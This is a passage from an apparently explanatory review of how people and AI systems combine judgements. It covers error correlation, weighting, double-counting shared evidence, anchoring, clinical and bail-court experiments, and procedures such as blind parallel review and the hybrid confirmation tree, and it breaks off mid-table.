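
Both parties are perfectly calibrated. The doctor gives five patients a 60% chance of being ill and ten a 30% chance, and three patients in each group are ill. The same holds for the program. If each answers "ill" only when its estimate is above 50%, each is right about 19 of the 24 patients. A 30% estimate is further from 50% than a 60% estimate is, so a hospital that follows the more confident party declares everyone healthy. It is right about only 18 patients and misses all six who are ill. Averaging the two estimates gives the same result.

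Calibration fails to protect the hospital because it describes each party's estimates separately. In this example, when the program gives a patient a 30% chance and the doctor gives 60%, the true chance is 100%. A hospital with records of both estimates and the outcomes would discover this and could classify all 24 patients correctly. Without records, it could still use the exception for certainty by following the doctor except where the program gave a 0% chance, and it would be right about 21 patients. An estimate of 5% would not generally be low enough to justify overriding the doctor, because what the doctor knows could change it.

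The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that combinations usually fail. Combining can help when errors are independent. In the classic result, a majority of independent jurors, each more often right than wrong, is more accurate than one juror. If success is instead measured by the squared error of a probability, the average of two probabilities is never worse than the worse of them. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to questions with more than two possible answers.

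### How clinicians settled their disagreements

Campagner and colleagues let the final decision depend on anything in the case, such as a shadow that makes the radiologist look again, so the theorem does not rule out a gain. The earlier rule, that the person's successful overrides must outnumber the mistaken ones, assumes that the algorithm is more accurate and that the final decision keeps any answer the two agree on. If either could be more accurate, decisions that follow the algorithm when the two disagree must also be right more often than wrong.

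They then examined data from seven clinical tasks, including the knee scans, in which clinicians answered before and after seeing an AI system's answer. Clinicians and AI achieved complementary team performance on only three. The table shows error correlations calculated from their counts. It also compares how often clinicians settled disagreements correctly with how often they would have done so by always following the more accurate party.

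| Task | Error correlation | Settled correctly | By following the better party | Beat both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 0.04 | 49% | 56% | No |
| Heart traces | 0.35 | 55% | 68% | No |
| Spinal X-rays | 0.01 | 86% | 52% | Yes |
| Bleeding in the gut | 0.16 | 52% | 68% | No |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 0.37 | 56% | 57% | No |
| Ulcerative colitis | 0.13 | 58% | 55% | Yes |
| Colorectal lesions | 0.36 | 69% | 58% | Yes |

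Error correlation does not distinguish the teams that succeeded from those that failed. The knee-scan team had nearly independent errors and failed, while the colorectal team had one of the highest correlations and succeeded. Low correlation creates disagreements, which leave room for a gain, but the knee radiologists resolved theirs no better than chance. Seven tasks are too few to establish a general pattern, and the best result comes from 288 readings of only 12 X-ray images.

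The clinicians also changed some answers that the system had agreed with. Campagner and colleagues therefore give a more general condition. The penalty is the number of right agreed answers that the person abandons, minus the number of wrong ones that she corrects. The team beats both members if and only if successes exceed mistakes by more than the penalty, both among the decisions that side with the person and among those that side with the algorithm. For the spinal X-rays, the penalty was 16 − 10 = 6. The margin was 45 − 9 = 36 for decisions that sided with the clinician and 38 − 5 = 33 for those that sided with the system, so the team easily met the condition.

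The system was more accurate than the clinicians in all four failures and less accurate in all three successes. By Campagner and colleagues' counts, clinicians in each of the four failures kept their own answer in most disagreements, and were wrong more often than right when they did. They corrected the system too readily, which does not fit well with the "dominance trap" the paper describes, in which a strong algorithm discourages people from correcting it. A more accurate algorithm also raises the standard that the team has to meet, which alone would make failures more common.

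### Weighting two numbers

In the earlier house-price example, a plain average was better than either estimate, but a plain average is not always the best combination. Suppose a surveyor and a program estimate house prices, and neither is too high or too low on average. Let σ₁ be the smaller typical error and σ₂ the larger, where "typical error" means the square root of the average squared error. If the weaker estimate gets weight *v* and the better one gets 1 − *v*, the average squared error of the combination is

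(1 − *v*)²σ₁² + *v*²σ₂² + 2*v*(1 − *v*)ρσ₁σ₂

Here ρ is the correlation between the two errors in price. The expression is smallest when

*v* = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The weaker estimate should therefore get a positive weight only if ρ is below σ₁/σ₂, the ratio of the smaller error to the larger. With typical errors of $10,000 and $20,000, the limit is 0.5. The table gives the results in thousands of dollars.

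| ρ | Best weight on the weaker estimate | Error with the best weights | Error of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 26% | 7.7 | 9.7 |
| 0 | 20% | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| 0.3 | 11% | 9.8 | 12.4 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10.0 | 13.2 |
| 0.8 | −33% | 8.9 | 14.3 |

If two methods have independent errors of 10 and 20, combining their estimates with the best weights reduces the error from 10 to 8.9, but a plain average raises it to 11.2. A plain average of two independent estimates beats the better one only if the larger error is less than about 1.7 times the smaller, so it suits estimates of similar quality.

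The negative weight in the last row follows from the high correlation. If both estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction and the weaker one is wrong by more, a weaker estimate far above the better one suggests that both are too high. Steyvers and colleagues found a similar rule for classification, where more correlation lowers the accuracy of a person–network pair only while the correlation is below the ratio of the weaker party's ability to the stronger's. Negative weights are risky in practice. Someone who used the −33% weight when the true correlation was 0.3 would have a typical error of 13, which is worse than ignoring the program.

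### Two kinds of combination

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) prove in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* that a team cannot beat both its members if it gives the person the same weight in every case. This seems to contradict the house-price example, where giving the weaker estimate a constant weight of 20% beat both estimates.

Donahue and colleagues divide cases into types and assume that the team's average error on each type lies between the person's and the algorithm's. This assumption fits a yes-or-no decision in which someone sides with either the person or the algorithm. It rules out the gain from averaging numerical estimates, whose errors can partly cancel.

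Under their assumption, a team can gain only by relying on the person more for some types of case than for others. In their example, doctors and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, and the patients are split evenly between two types.

| | Doctors' error | Algorithm's error | Weight on the doctors | Team's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
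| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.45 |

When the algorithm is the better party overall, the team's gain over it is

covariance between the weight on the doctors and their advantage − average weight × overall gap

The doctors' advantage on a type is the algorithm's error minus theirs. The covariance measures how much the weight on the doctors rises with their advantage, and here it is 0.175. The second term is the loss from giving the weaker party any weight, 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, so the gain is 0.05. If the doctors' errors were 1.00 and 0.50 and the algorithm's 0.35 and 0.65, the averages would be unchanged, but the same weights would give the team an error of 0.525, slightly worse than the algorithm's. The team can still gain when both parties find the same type of patient harder, provided that their relative strengths differ enough.

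The average error for type 2 patients, however, rises from 0.35 with the doctors alone to 0.46. Donahue and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, any team that beats both members must do at least as badly as the unaided person on some type.

### When nobody knows how good the algorithm is

The best weights depend on the algorithm's accuracy, which a new user may not know. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider a scientist who predicts the results of experiments. She can easily get hundreds of predictions from a language model and compare them with her own, but running the experiments to find out which are right is expensive. She wants a way of using the model that will reduce her error at any level of model accuracy she considers plausible.

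If the model's errors are unrelated to hers, or tend to go in the opposite direction, she can always find one. She needs to believe only that its predictions have at least some minimum relation to the truth, and then give a small weight to whatever in them she could not have predicted from her own. If the errors are positively correlated, she can find a safe rule only when

shared error < (model's minimum relation to the truth) × (share of noise in her own predictions)

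The quantities on either side of the "less than" sign are covariances, which measure how strongly two things vary together. If a quarter of the variation in an expert's predictions is noise, she can be sure of benefiting only if the model's relation to the truth is more than four times as strong as the worst shared error she considers possible. An expert whose predictions contain little noise can therefore seldom be sure of benefiting.

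Byun and Wilder measured error correlations between people and OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and 0.216 on 43 social science experiments. The ForecastBench figure probably exaggerates how alike the forecasters were. If two people each give an event a 40% chance and it happens, both are 60 points too low, even if they used entirely different evidence.

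Asking the models to reason differently from people seldom helped. Of 12 pairings of prompt and task, only a request for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments made the correlation negative. This raised the model's own squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351 but improved the result of combining its predictions with people's. After statistical adjustment, the people's predictions alone had a squared error of 0.00524. Adding the ordinary model reduced it to 0.00510, and adding the contrarian one reduced it to 0.00490.

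### Counting the same evidence twice

Shared evidence is another danger when combining two judgements. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A doctor hears a heart murmur that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. Multiplying the odds by this ratio, called the likelihood ratio, gives the odds after the finding. A program then reports a high risk, a result that is six times as common in patients with the disease.

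If the two pieces of evidence are independent among patients with the disease and among those without it, the odds become 4 × 6 to 9, or 24 to 9, which is a 73% chance of disease. But suppose a nurse had already entered the murmur in the record, and the program's result fully reflects it. The murmur then adds no further evidence, so the correct odds are 6 to 9, a 40% chance. A doctor who multiplies by both ratios counts the murmur twice, and if she treats patients whose chance of disease is above 50%, she will treat this one by mistake.

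Psychologists and economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues study its effect with a model in which a person and an AI system each see some of a large pool of equally useful clues. Information overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows their own accuracy and the AI's but treats the two judgements as independent.

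Suppose the person has ten clues of her own, and what everyone knew beforehand is worth another ten. Her expected squared error is then 1/20, in suitable units. If the AI has *n* clues, its expected error alone is 1/(10 + *n*). With *T* = 20 + *n*, the error of the person who uses the AI is

1/*T* + 2λ*n*/*T*²

The second term is the penalty for overlap. Whether the person with the AI beats both the person alone and the AI alone depends on the overlap and on how much the AI knows:

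| Information overlap | When the person with the AI beats both |
|---|---|
| 25% | When the AI has up to 25 clues |
| 60% | When the AI has between 5 and 12 clues |
| 80% | Never |

At 60% overlap, an AI with two clues makes the person's judgement worse, because it adds less than one new clue on average and leads her to count the shared clues twice. If the AI has 15 clues, she does better with it than on her own, but the AI alone would do better still. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues show that below 50% overlap, even a weak AI helps. A person who allowed for the overlap correctly would always benefit from the AI, so every failure in this model comes from misusing the AI's answer.

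The model also implies that if AI systems keep improving and people never learn to allow for overlap, the AI alone will eventually be the best choice. Feedback or training might help people learn this. The researchers argue that overlap should stay roughly constant as an AI system improves, because the system picks up familiar and unfamiliar clues in fixed proportions. This may hold while the system draws on the same records, but a new sensor could give it clues that no doctor has.

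The model also leaves out differences in method. In it, both parties use their clues perfectly, so the person can gain only from clues she lacks. In the photograph experiment, people and networks saw the same pictures but often got different ones wrong. Two parties with the same information can therefore have a fairly low error correlation, and a second reading of the same scan may be valuable even though it adds no new evidence.

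It helps the doctor who heard the murmur to know whether the program has already used that finding. If it has, she can start from the program's result and adjust it only for what the record leaves out, such as how ill the patient looks. As with the bail score, rerunning the program without the murmur would show how much the murmur affected the result.

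## What happens when people see the algorithm's answer before deciding?

Most deployed tools show their output to the person making the decision, often before she has formed her own view. A hospital that uses a tool this way may get little more information from the person and the tool together than from one of them alone.

### How two judgements become one

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. In the earlier example, a radiologist and a program are each right on 80 of 100 scans and err independently. Suppose the radiologist sees the program's answer from the start and adopts it in half of the cases where she would have disagreed. The last column shows what happens if she adopts it in all of them.

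| | Separate readings | Adopts half | Adopts all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 | 80 |
| Only the radiologist right | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Only the program right | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 | 20 |

She is right on 80 scans in every column, so a hospital that tracked only her accuracy would see no difference. But the middle column matches the earlier result for two judges with an error correlation of 0.5, so a third judge could add only half as much.

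A person may also look for evidence that supports the program's answer. If software marks a spot on the left lung, a radiologist may look there first and mistake the shadow of a blood vessel for a tumour. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a warning from breast imaging researchers that any risk score or heatmap may have such effects. It adds that the usual measures of accuracy and reading time may not capture them.

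Rejecting the algorithm's answer also leaves only one judgement. In early experiments that Steyvers and Kumar review, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes preferred to rely on a human, even though the algorithm was more accurate on average. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024) similarly conclude from the literature, in *Advice from artificial intelligence*, that people tend to hold past mistakes against AI advisors more than against human ones.

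Participants in the early experiments on algorithm aversion chose between the algorithm and the human only once, and never learned how their choice turned out. Steyvers and Kumar report that later experiments, which let people decide case by case, found no general aversion. In one of them, how much people relied on the AI depended on their own confidence, the AI's confidence and the AI's overall accuracy, and their strategy was close to the best possible.

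### The overall record

The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare experiments that used different scales, it expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of five points.

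Teams did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. The table compares them with the better of the person and the AI.

| Results included | Team compared with the better party (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
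| Person stronger alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

On average, AI helped people, but leaving the task to whichever of the two did better alone would have worked better still. Results were significantly better for creative tasks than for decisions, but with only 34 results for creative tasks, it is unclear whether teams doing them outperform both the person and the AI working alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an algorithm are also better at judging when to trust it. Their results can be explained without this, because a stronger AI also raises the standard that the team has to meet. Teams with a stronger AI showed a larger improvement over the person alone (0.74), but still did worse than the AI alone.

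The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because researchers identify the better party from the results of the same experiment. When the two are close, the better score is probably partly luck. This bias cannot explain the large loss where the AI was clearly stronger. The results also varied far more than chance would produce, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular hospital or bank.

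Many of the AI systems in those experiments are now outdated. *AutoAnalysis*, the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, covers only generative AI, such as language models, and almost none of its experiments were in the earlier review. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The estimate of this shortfall comes from 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. The confidence intervals of the two reviews overlap, so there is no clear evidence that the shortfall has grown. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers for the 2026 review. A model from a different developer checked samples of their work and agreed with 90% of the decisions at the first stage of selection and 83% at the second.

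The newer review also found better results on both comparisons when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. This favours complementary arrangements, but the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. The 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned subtasks in advance, too few to show a clear effect.

These averages do not show why people use advice badly. People may give it too much or too little weight overall, count the same evidence twice, or follow it in the wrong cases.

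### Giving advice the wrong weight

In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) tested how much weight doctors give to AI. In late 2025, 372 Danish family doctors read descriptions of imaginary patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The doctors estimated the chance of infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated it again. The researchers randomly assigned doctors to be told that the result came from either a dipstick, a familiar urine test, or an AI tool. Both methods gave a positive result for 80% of patients with an infection and a negative result for 60% of patients without one.

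On average, doctors changed their estimates by 18 percentage points after a dipstick result and 11 after an AI result. About a third of the doctors with the AI tool hardly changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those with the dipstick.

At this level of accuracy, a positive result doubles the odds of infection, while a negative one divides them by three. A doctor who puts the chance of infection at 50% should raise it to 67% after a positive result or lower it to 25% after a negative one. The doctors allowed for this difference with the dipstick but not with the AI tool. They adjusted their estimates by about the right amount after the tool's positive results but too little after its negative ones, so they prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

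Some of this caution may have been reasonable, because the AI tool used the patient's medical history, part of which the doctor had just read, while the dipstick result was new evidence. But in a later stage of the experiment, described below, doctors barely adjusted for overlap between the tool's information and their own, even when the researchers told them about it.

The weight people give to advice can change with experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Some still rejected about half, while others accepted nearly all. Radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or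 they may have stopped checking it carefully. Patient mortality did not change, but it depends on too many other things to show which explanation is correct.

### Treating shared evidence as independent

Radiologists who look at the same image as an AI system share much of its evidence. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how radiologists account for this overlap. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients. Depending on the case, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's estimated probability of each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI, an academic model from 2019 called CheXpert, used only the image. The researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five specialists.

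The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and seeing its predictions brought their estimates 18% closer to the AI's. Yet their accuracy did not improve on average, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4%. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, but made radiologists less accurate when it was unsure.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues used a model of how people update their beliefs:

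log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(own odds)

The radiologist's own odds are those she would give without the AI. A radiologist who combined the evidence perfectly would have *b* and *d* equal to 1, and would use a likelihood ratio that counted only what the AI added to her own evidence. In the version that fitted best, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, and radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own. They therefore gave the AI too little weight and ignored the overlap between its evidence and theirs.

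The two mistakes can partly cancel out. The doctor in the earlier example heard a murmur and then saw a program's result. With these weights, she would put the chance of disease at 44% whether or not the program had already used the murmur. This is close to the correct 40% if it had, but far below the correct 73% if it had not.

Giving the AI too little weight cannot alone explain why some readings got worse, because the radiologist's estimate would still move in the right direction, just not far enough. Ignoring the overlap can move it in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts the chance for one patient at 50%, and the AI puts it at 30%. If she treats the AI's figure as independent evidence, she will raise her estimate, to 59% with the weights above, because 30% is three times the average. But if the AI usually gives about 50% to scans that she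 rates at 50%, then 30% is unusually low and should reduce her estimate. The radiologists made this kind of mistake when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%. Seeing the prediction raised their estimates on average, although correct use of the evidence would have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this model, so the exact weights are less certain than the finding of no improvement. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found, in a separate experiment, that people gave AI recommendations too little weight.

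Huang and colleagues tested the second mistake more directly. In the later stage of their experiment, doctors saw a dipstick result and an AI result that always agreed. The researchers told some doctors that the AI had already used the dipstick result and told others that it had not. In the first case, the dipstick result added little or nothing to the AI result. Both groups still changed their estimates by almost the same amount, although a notice about the overlap appeared with every patient.

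Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how a hospital should assign cases if radiologists keep making these mistakes. It should send most cases to either the AI or an unaided radiologist, and few to a radiologist who has seen the AI's prediction. A complementary arrangement would therefore work better than this supplementary one. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the hospital should send many more cases to radiologists who see the AI's prediction.

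### Failing to tell good advice from bad

People can give advice a sensible weight on average and still follow it in the wrong cases. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) studied this in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. They asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong. A choice scored 1 if a panel of experts considered it best, 0.5 if fair and 0 if poor.

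| Recommendation | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Right | 0.384 |
| Wrong | 0.299 |
| All recommendations | 0.356 |

The small gain from right recommendations could be due to chance, but the loss from wrong ones was statistically significant. There were twice as many right recommendations as wrong ones, so the gains and losses cancelled out. A clinician who followed every recommendation would have scored 0.667, so clinicians also gave the advice too little weight.

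The researchers labelled each recommendation as the output of a different model, so clinicians could not learn how far to trust any of them, which made it hard to do better. Clinicians who said they were more familiar with machine learning tended to score lower. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all.

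In studies that use a real AI system's mistakes, it is also hard to separate the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the case. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), 69 doctors were less accurate on the cases that the AI got wrong, even when they had not seen its prediction, probably because those cases were harder for everyone. Simply comparing doctors' accuracy after right and wrong advice will therefore count some mistakes that they would have made anyway as effects of the advice. Jacobs and colleagues avoided this problem by giving right and wrong recommendations for the same patients.

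In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen proposed three principles for decisions made with an algorithm's help, which *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) lists. People should predict more accurately with the algorithm than without it. They should judge its accuracy and their own correctly, and rely on it accordingly. Their use of it should not be biased by race, gender or other sensitive attributes. Green and Chen then asked online participants to make predictions about criminal defendants and loan applicants with the help of a risk score. The participants consistently met only the first principle. They could not tell how accurate they or the score were, and did not adjust their reliance to the score's performance. This is direct evidence that people can fail to tell good advice from bad, but the participants had no professional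 experience of such decisions.

### A judge with and without a risk score

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested a risk-scoring tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in a real court in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. At a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. The tool scores the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one, and a formula turns these scores into a recommendation. Court staff gave the judge the scores and the recommendation only if the case number was even, so the selection of cases was effectively random.

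In the first 1,891 cases, the score barely changed how often the judge required bail. The judge released 705 of 943 people on a signed promise when deciding without the score, and 705 of 948 when deciding with it. But the score did influence some decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of cases without the score and 76% with it.

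It is difficult to tell whether those changes were improvements because, as with detention, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The random assignment solves part of this problem. Let *F* be the share of people who were released on a promise and missed court, *B* the share who had to post bail, and *P* the unknown share who would miss court if everyone were released on a promise. The judge makes a mistake by releasing someone who then misses court, or by requiring bail from someone who would have returned anyway. The share of wrong decisions is

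*F* + (*B* − (*P* − *F*)) = 2*F* + *B* − *P*

*P* should be about the same in both groups, so it cancels out of the comparison. *F* was 23.1% without the score and 23.3% with it, and *B* was 25.2% without it and 25.6% with it. The rate of wrong decisions was therefore higher with the score by about 2 × 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.8 percentage points. The same calculation gives a decrease of 1.7 points for new crimes and an increase of 2.0 for violent ones. All these differences could easily be due to chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement.

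The researchers also found that following the score's recommendations every time would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who did not need it. The trial is therefore weak evidence for any of the three failures. The judge's changes of mind did not improve accuracy overall, but the score may have offered little good advice, and giving it more weight could have made decisions worse. A language model also did worse than the judge, but that result is from 2024 and is weak evidence about current models.

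In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider research on courts and concludes that algorithmic tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Do explanations and confidence scores help?

The strongest evidence that explanations of an algorithm's answer do not help is Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review, which found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed teams' results. An explanation could still, in principle, help with all three failures by showing what evidence an algorithm used and where its reasoning is weak.

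The antidepressant experiment suggests that explanations can also fail to protect people from bad advice. When a wrong recommendation came with a list of the four aspects of the patient's history behind it, clinicians scored 0.262, significantly below the 0.357 they scored without advice. They scored 0.298 when wrong recommendations had no explanation. That was not significantly different from 0.262, so the experiment does not show that the explanation made wrong advice more harmful.

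The best evidence in favour of explanations is the 2026 review, in which people gained more from generative AI when it explained its answers. But the review reports no such link when the person and the AI together are compared with whichever of them does better alone. Explanations would produce this pattern if they only persuaded people to follow a stronger AI more often, without helping them recognise its mistakes.

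Explanations may be more useful for teaching. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) proposes explanations that contrast the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made, so that the person learns where their reasoning goes wrong. AuntMinnieEurope describes breast-imaging research in which explanations helped less experienced readers more than experienced ones, perhaps because they had more to learn.

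The evidence on confidence scores is also mixed. In the case-by-case experiments that Steyvers and Kumar review, people made good use of the AI's confidence. But in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, uncertain predictions made radiologists less accurate. The radiologists saw a probability for every condition, which is a measure of confidence. A hospital could hide uncertain predictions, but it would lose information that would be useful to someone who combined it correctly with their own judgment.

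Huang and colleagues suggest two ways to design tools around these mistakes. A tool could combine the dipstick result with its other information and show the doctor only the total, so that she never sees the dipstick result separately and cannot count it twice. This conflicts with current clinical practice and with efforts to make AI explainable. Alternatively, the tool could report only information the doctor does not have. She would then have to combine it with her own evidence, so she would need training and a clear account of what the tool had used.

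## How can the two judgements be kept independent and then combined?

Redesigning the tool's output is one way to deal with these mistakes. Another is to delay the moment when the person sees the algorithm's answer, or to keep it from her altogether. A hospital with a radiologist and a program could choose among three procedures:

- Judgement first: the two-step version described earlier, in which the radiologist records her answer before she sees the program's.
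- Blind parallel judgement: the radiologist and the program assess the scan separately. If they agree, the hospital accepts their answer. If they disagree, a third party, such as a second radiologist, decides.
- Formula: the radiologist and the program assess the scan separately, and a formula chosen in advance turns their answers into one.

### Five configurations

For France's data protection authority, the CNIL, Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, reviewed research on how people use algorithmic advice and distinguished five configurations:

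| Configuration | What happens | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Advice first | The person sees the system's answer, then accepts or replaces it | Supplementary |
| Alert only | The person acts only when the system flags a possible risk | Mainly complementary, since only the system assesses cases without an alert |
| Alternative after a first judgement | The person forms a judgement, then sees the system's answer | Supplementary |
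| Algorithmic allocation | Another algorithm applies a deferral rule | Complementary |
| Blind parallel judgement | The person and the system judge separately, and a third party settles disagreements, ideally in a blind review | Supplementary |

Barot prefers two arrangements: the person judges first and then sees the system's alternative, or the person and the system judge in parallel without seeing each other's answers. Both let the person form her own view instead of deferring to the system. Showing the system's advice first encourages her to anchor on it. Having the system only raise alerts is safe only if it detects every dangerous situation. Letting an algorithm allocate decisions between the person and the system keeps people from trusting the system too much or too little, but it puts a second automated system in charge. Barot thinks this does not satisfy EU data protection and AI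 law unless people intervene at several points.

These are mainly arguments about human oversight. Someone with a view of her own is better placed to reject a system's answer, but the team will not necessarily be more accurate. Barot adds the condition that the person must compare the two answers seriously instead of looking for confirmation of her own. A person is more likely to do this when she has not yet firmly made up her mind.

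### Recording a judgement first

Officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to assess the risk that prisoners will reoffend. They see its rating first, then confirm or change it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) report in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that officials disagree with the rating only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of prisoners rated high-risk go on to reoffend.

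The researchers imitated this process in an online experiment with 150 people from Spain. Participants read about three crimes, each with seven witness statements, and judged how likely the defendant was to be guilty. A fictitious AI system gave an assessment that matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Some participants saw the assessment before judging and others afterwards. In this experiment and a second one, wrong assessments made people less accurate, particularly when they saw them before judging.

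*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), suggests that when a task is not urgent, people should be asked for their own decision before they see the system's output, to detect those who simply follow the system.

A randomised trial with a more accurate AI found no such advantage. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, asked 70 US doctors to work through difficult cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who consulted the AI from the start scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting it. The difference between 85% and 82% was not significant, but the doctors who started with the AI did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored slightly higher than either group, but not significantly.

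The two studies are compatible. Agudo and colleagues looked at cases where the AI system was wrong, and recording a judgement first protects people from an AI system's mistakes. In the trial, the AI usually did better than the unaided doctors, so staying close to its answer did them little harm.

Barot notes that people may also find it hard to change their minds once they have decided, as the knee radiologists' reluctance to revise suggests. The doctors in the trial were more willing to revise, and after they saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI also wrote them a comparison of the two assessments, which may have made revising easier, but the trial did not test this separately. *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, suggests that AI output may help most when it disrupts people's work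 least, but requiring people to give their own answer first disrupts their work.

The model's judgement can also depend on the doctor's. Doctors in the trial who answered first pasted their answers into the AI system along with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggested that the doctor's answers influenced its analysis. A hospital can prevent this by giving the model only the case and comparing the answers afterwards.

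### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger and colleagues call their version of blind parallel judgement the hybrid confirmation tree. On a yes-or-no question, it amounts to a majority vote of two people and an AI, in which the second person judges only the cases where the first person and the AI disagree. Let *p* be the probability that each person is right and *a* the probability that the AI is right. If all errors are independent,

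accuracy = *p*² + 2*pa*(1 − *p*)

human judgements per case = 1 + *p*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *p*)

If both *p* and *a* are 80%, the tree has the same 89.6% accuracy as the earlier example with a third judge, and needs 1.32 human judgements per case. A vote among three people, with the third voting only if the first two disagree, would be equally accurate but would need 2.32.

The tree overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it, and it beats the AI alone only if they are right in most of those cases. With independent errors, this requires

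*a* < *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

If people are 80% accurate, the tree beats any AI that is less than 94% accurate. If they are 60% accurate, the limit falls to 69%.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. They took the answers of people who had worked without AI, formed every possible pair, and applied the rule. They compared the results with the final decisions of people who had seen the AI's advice. The table gives the tree's estimated advantage in percentage points.

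| Task | Advantage over AI advice | 95% interval | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 6.7 | 3.0 to 10.3 | 49% |
| Rearrest | 5.8 | 4.6 to 7.1 | 38% |
| Skin cancer, 20 dermatologists | 4.7 | −3.3 to 12.1 | 35% |
| Deepfake videos | 4.6 | 1.1 to 7.8 | 42% |
| Skin cancer, 109 dermatologists | 3.3 | 1.0 to 5.7 | 33% |
| True and false headlines | 3.0 | −4.2 to 9.9 | 48% |
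| Colon lesions, experts | 2.2 | 0.9 to 3.5 | 20% |
| Opinions in book reviews | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 | 22% |
| Colon lesions, non-experts | 1.1 | −0.1 to 2.5 | 25% |
| Opinions in beer reviews | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.3 | 30% |

The tree did better on every task, with an overall advantage of 4.45 points, although four of the differences could be due to chance.

The advantage comes from how each procedure settles disagreements. When the AI was right and the person wrong, people who saw its advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while the tree's second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person right, people who saw its advice kept their own answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. In 100 cases, this works out as follows:

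| | Cases | Right with AI advice | Right with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
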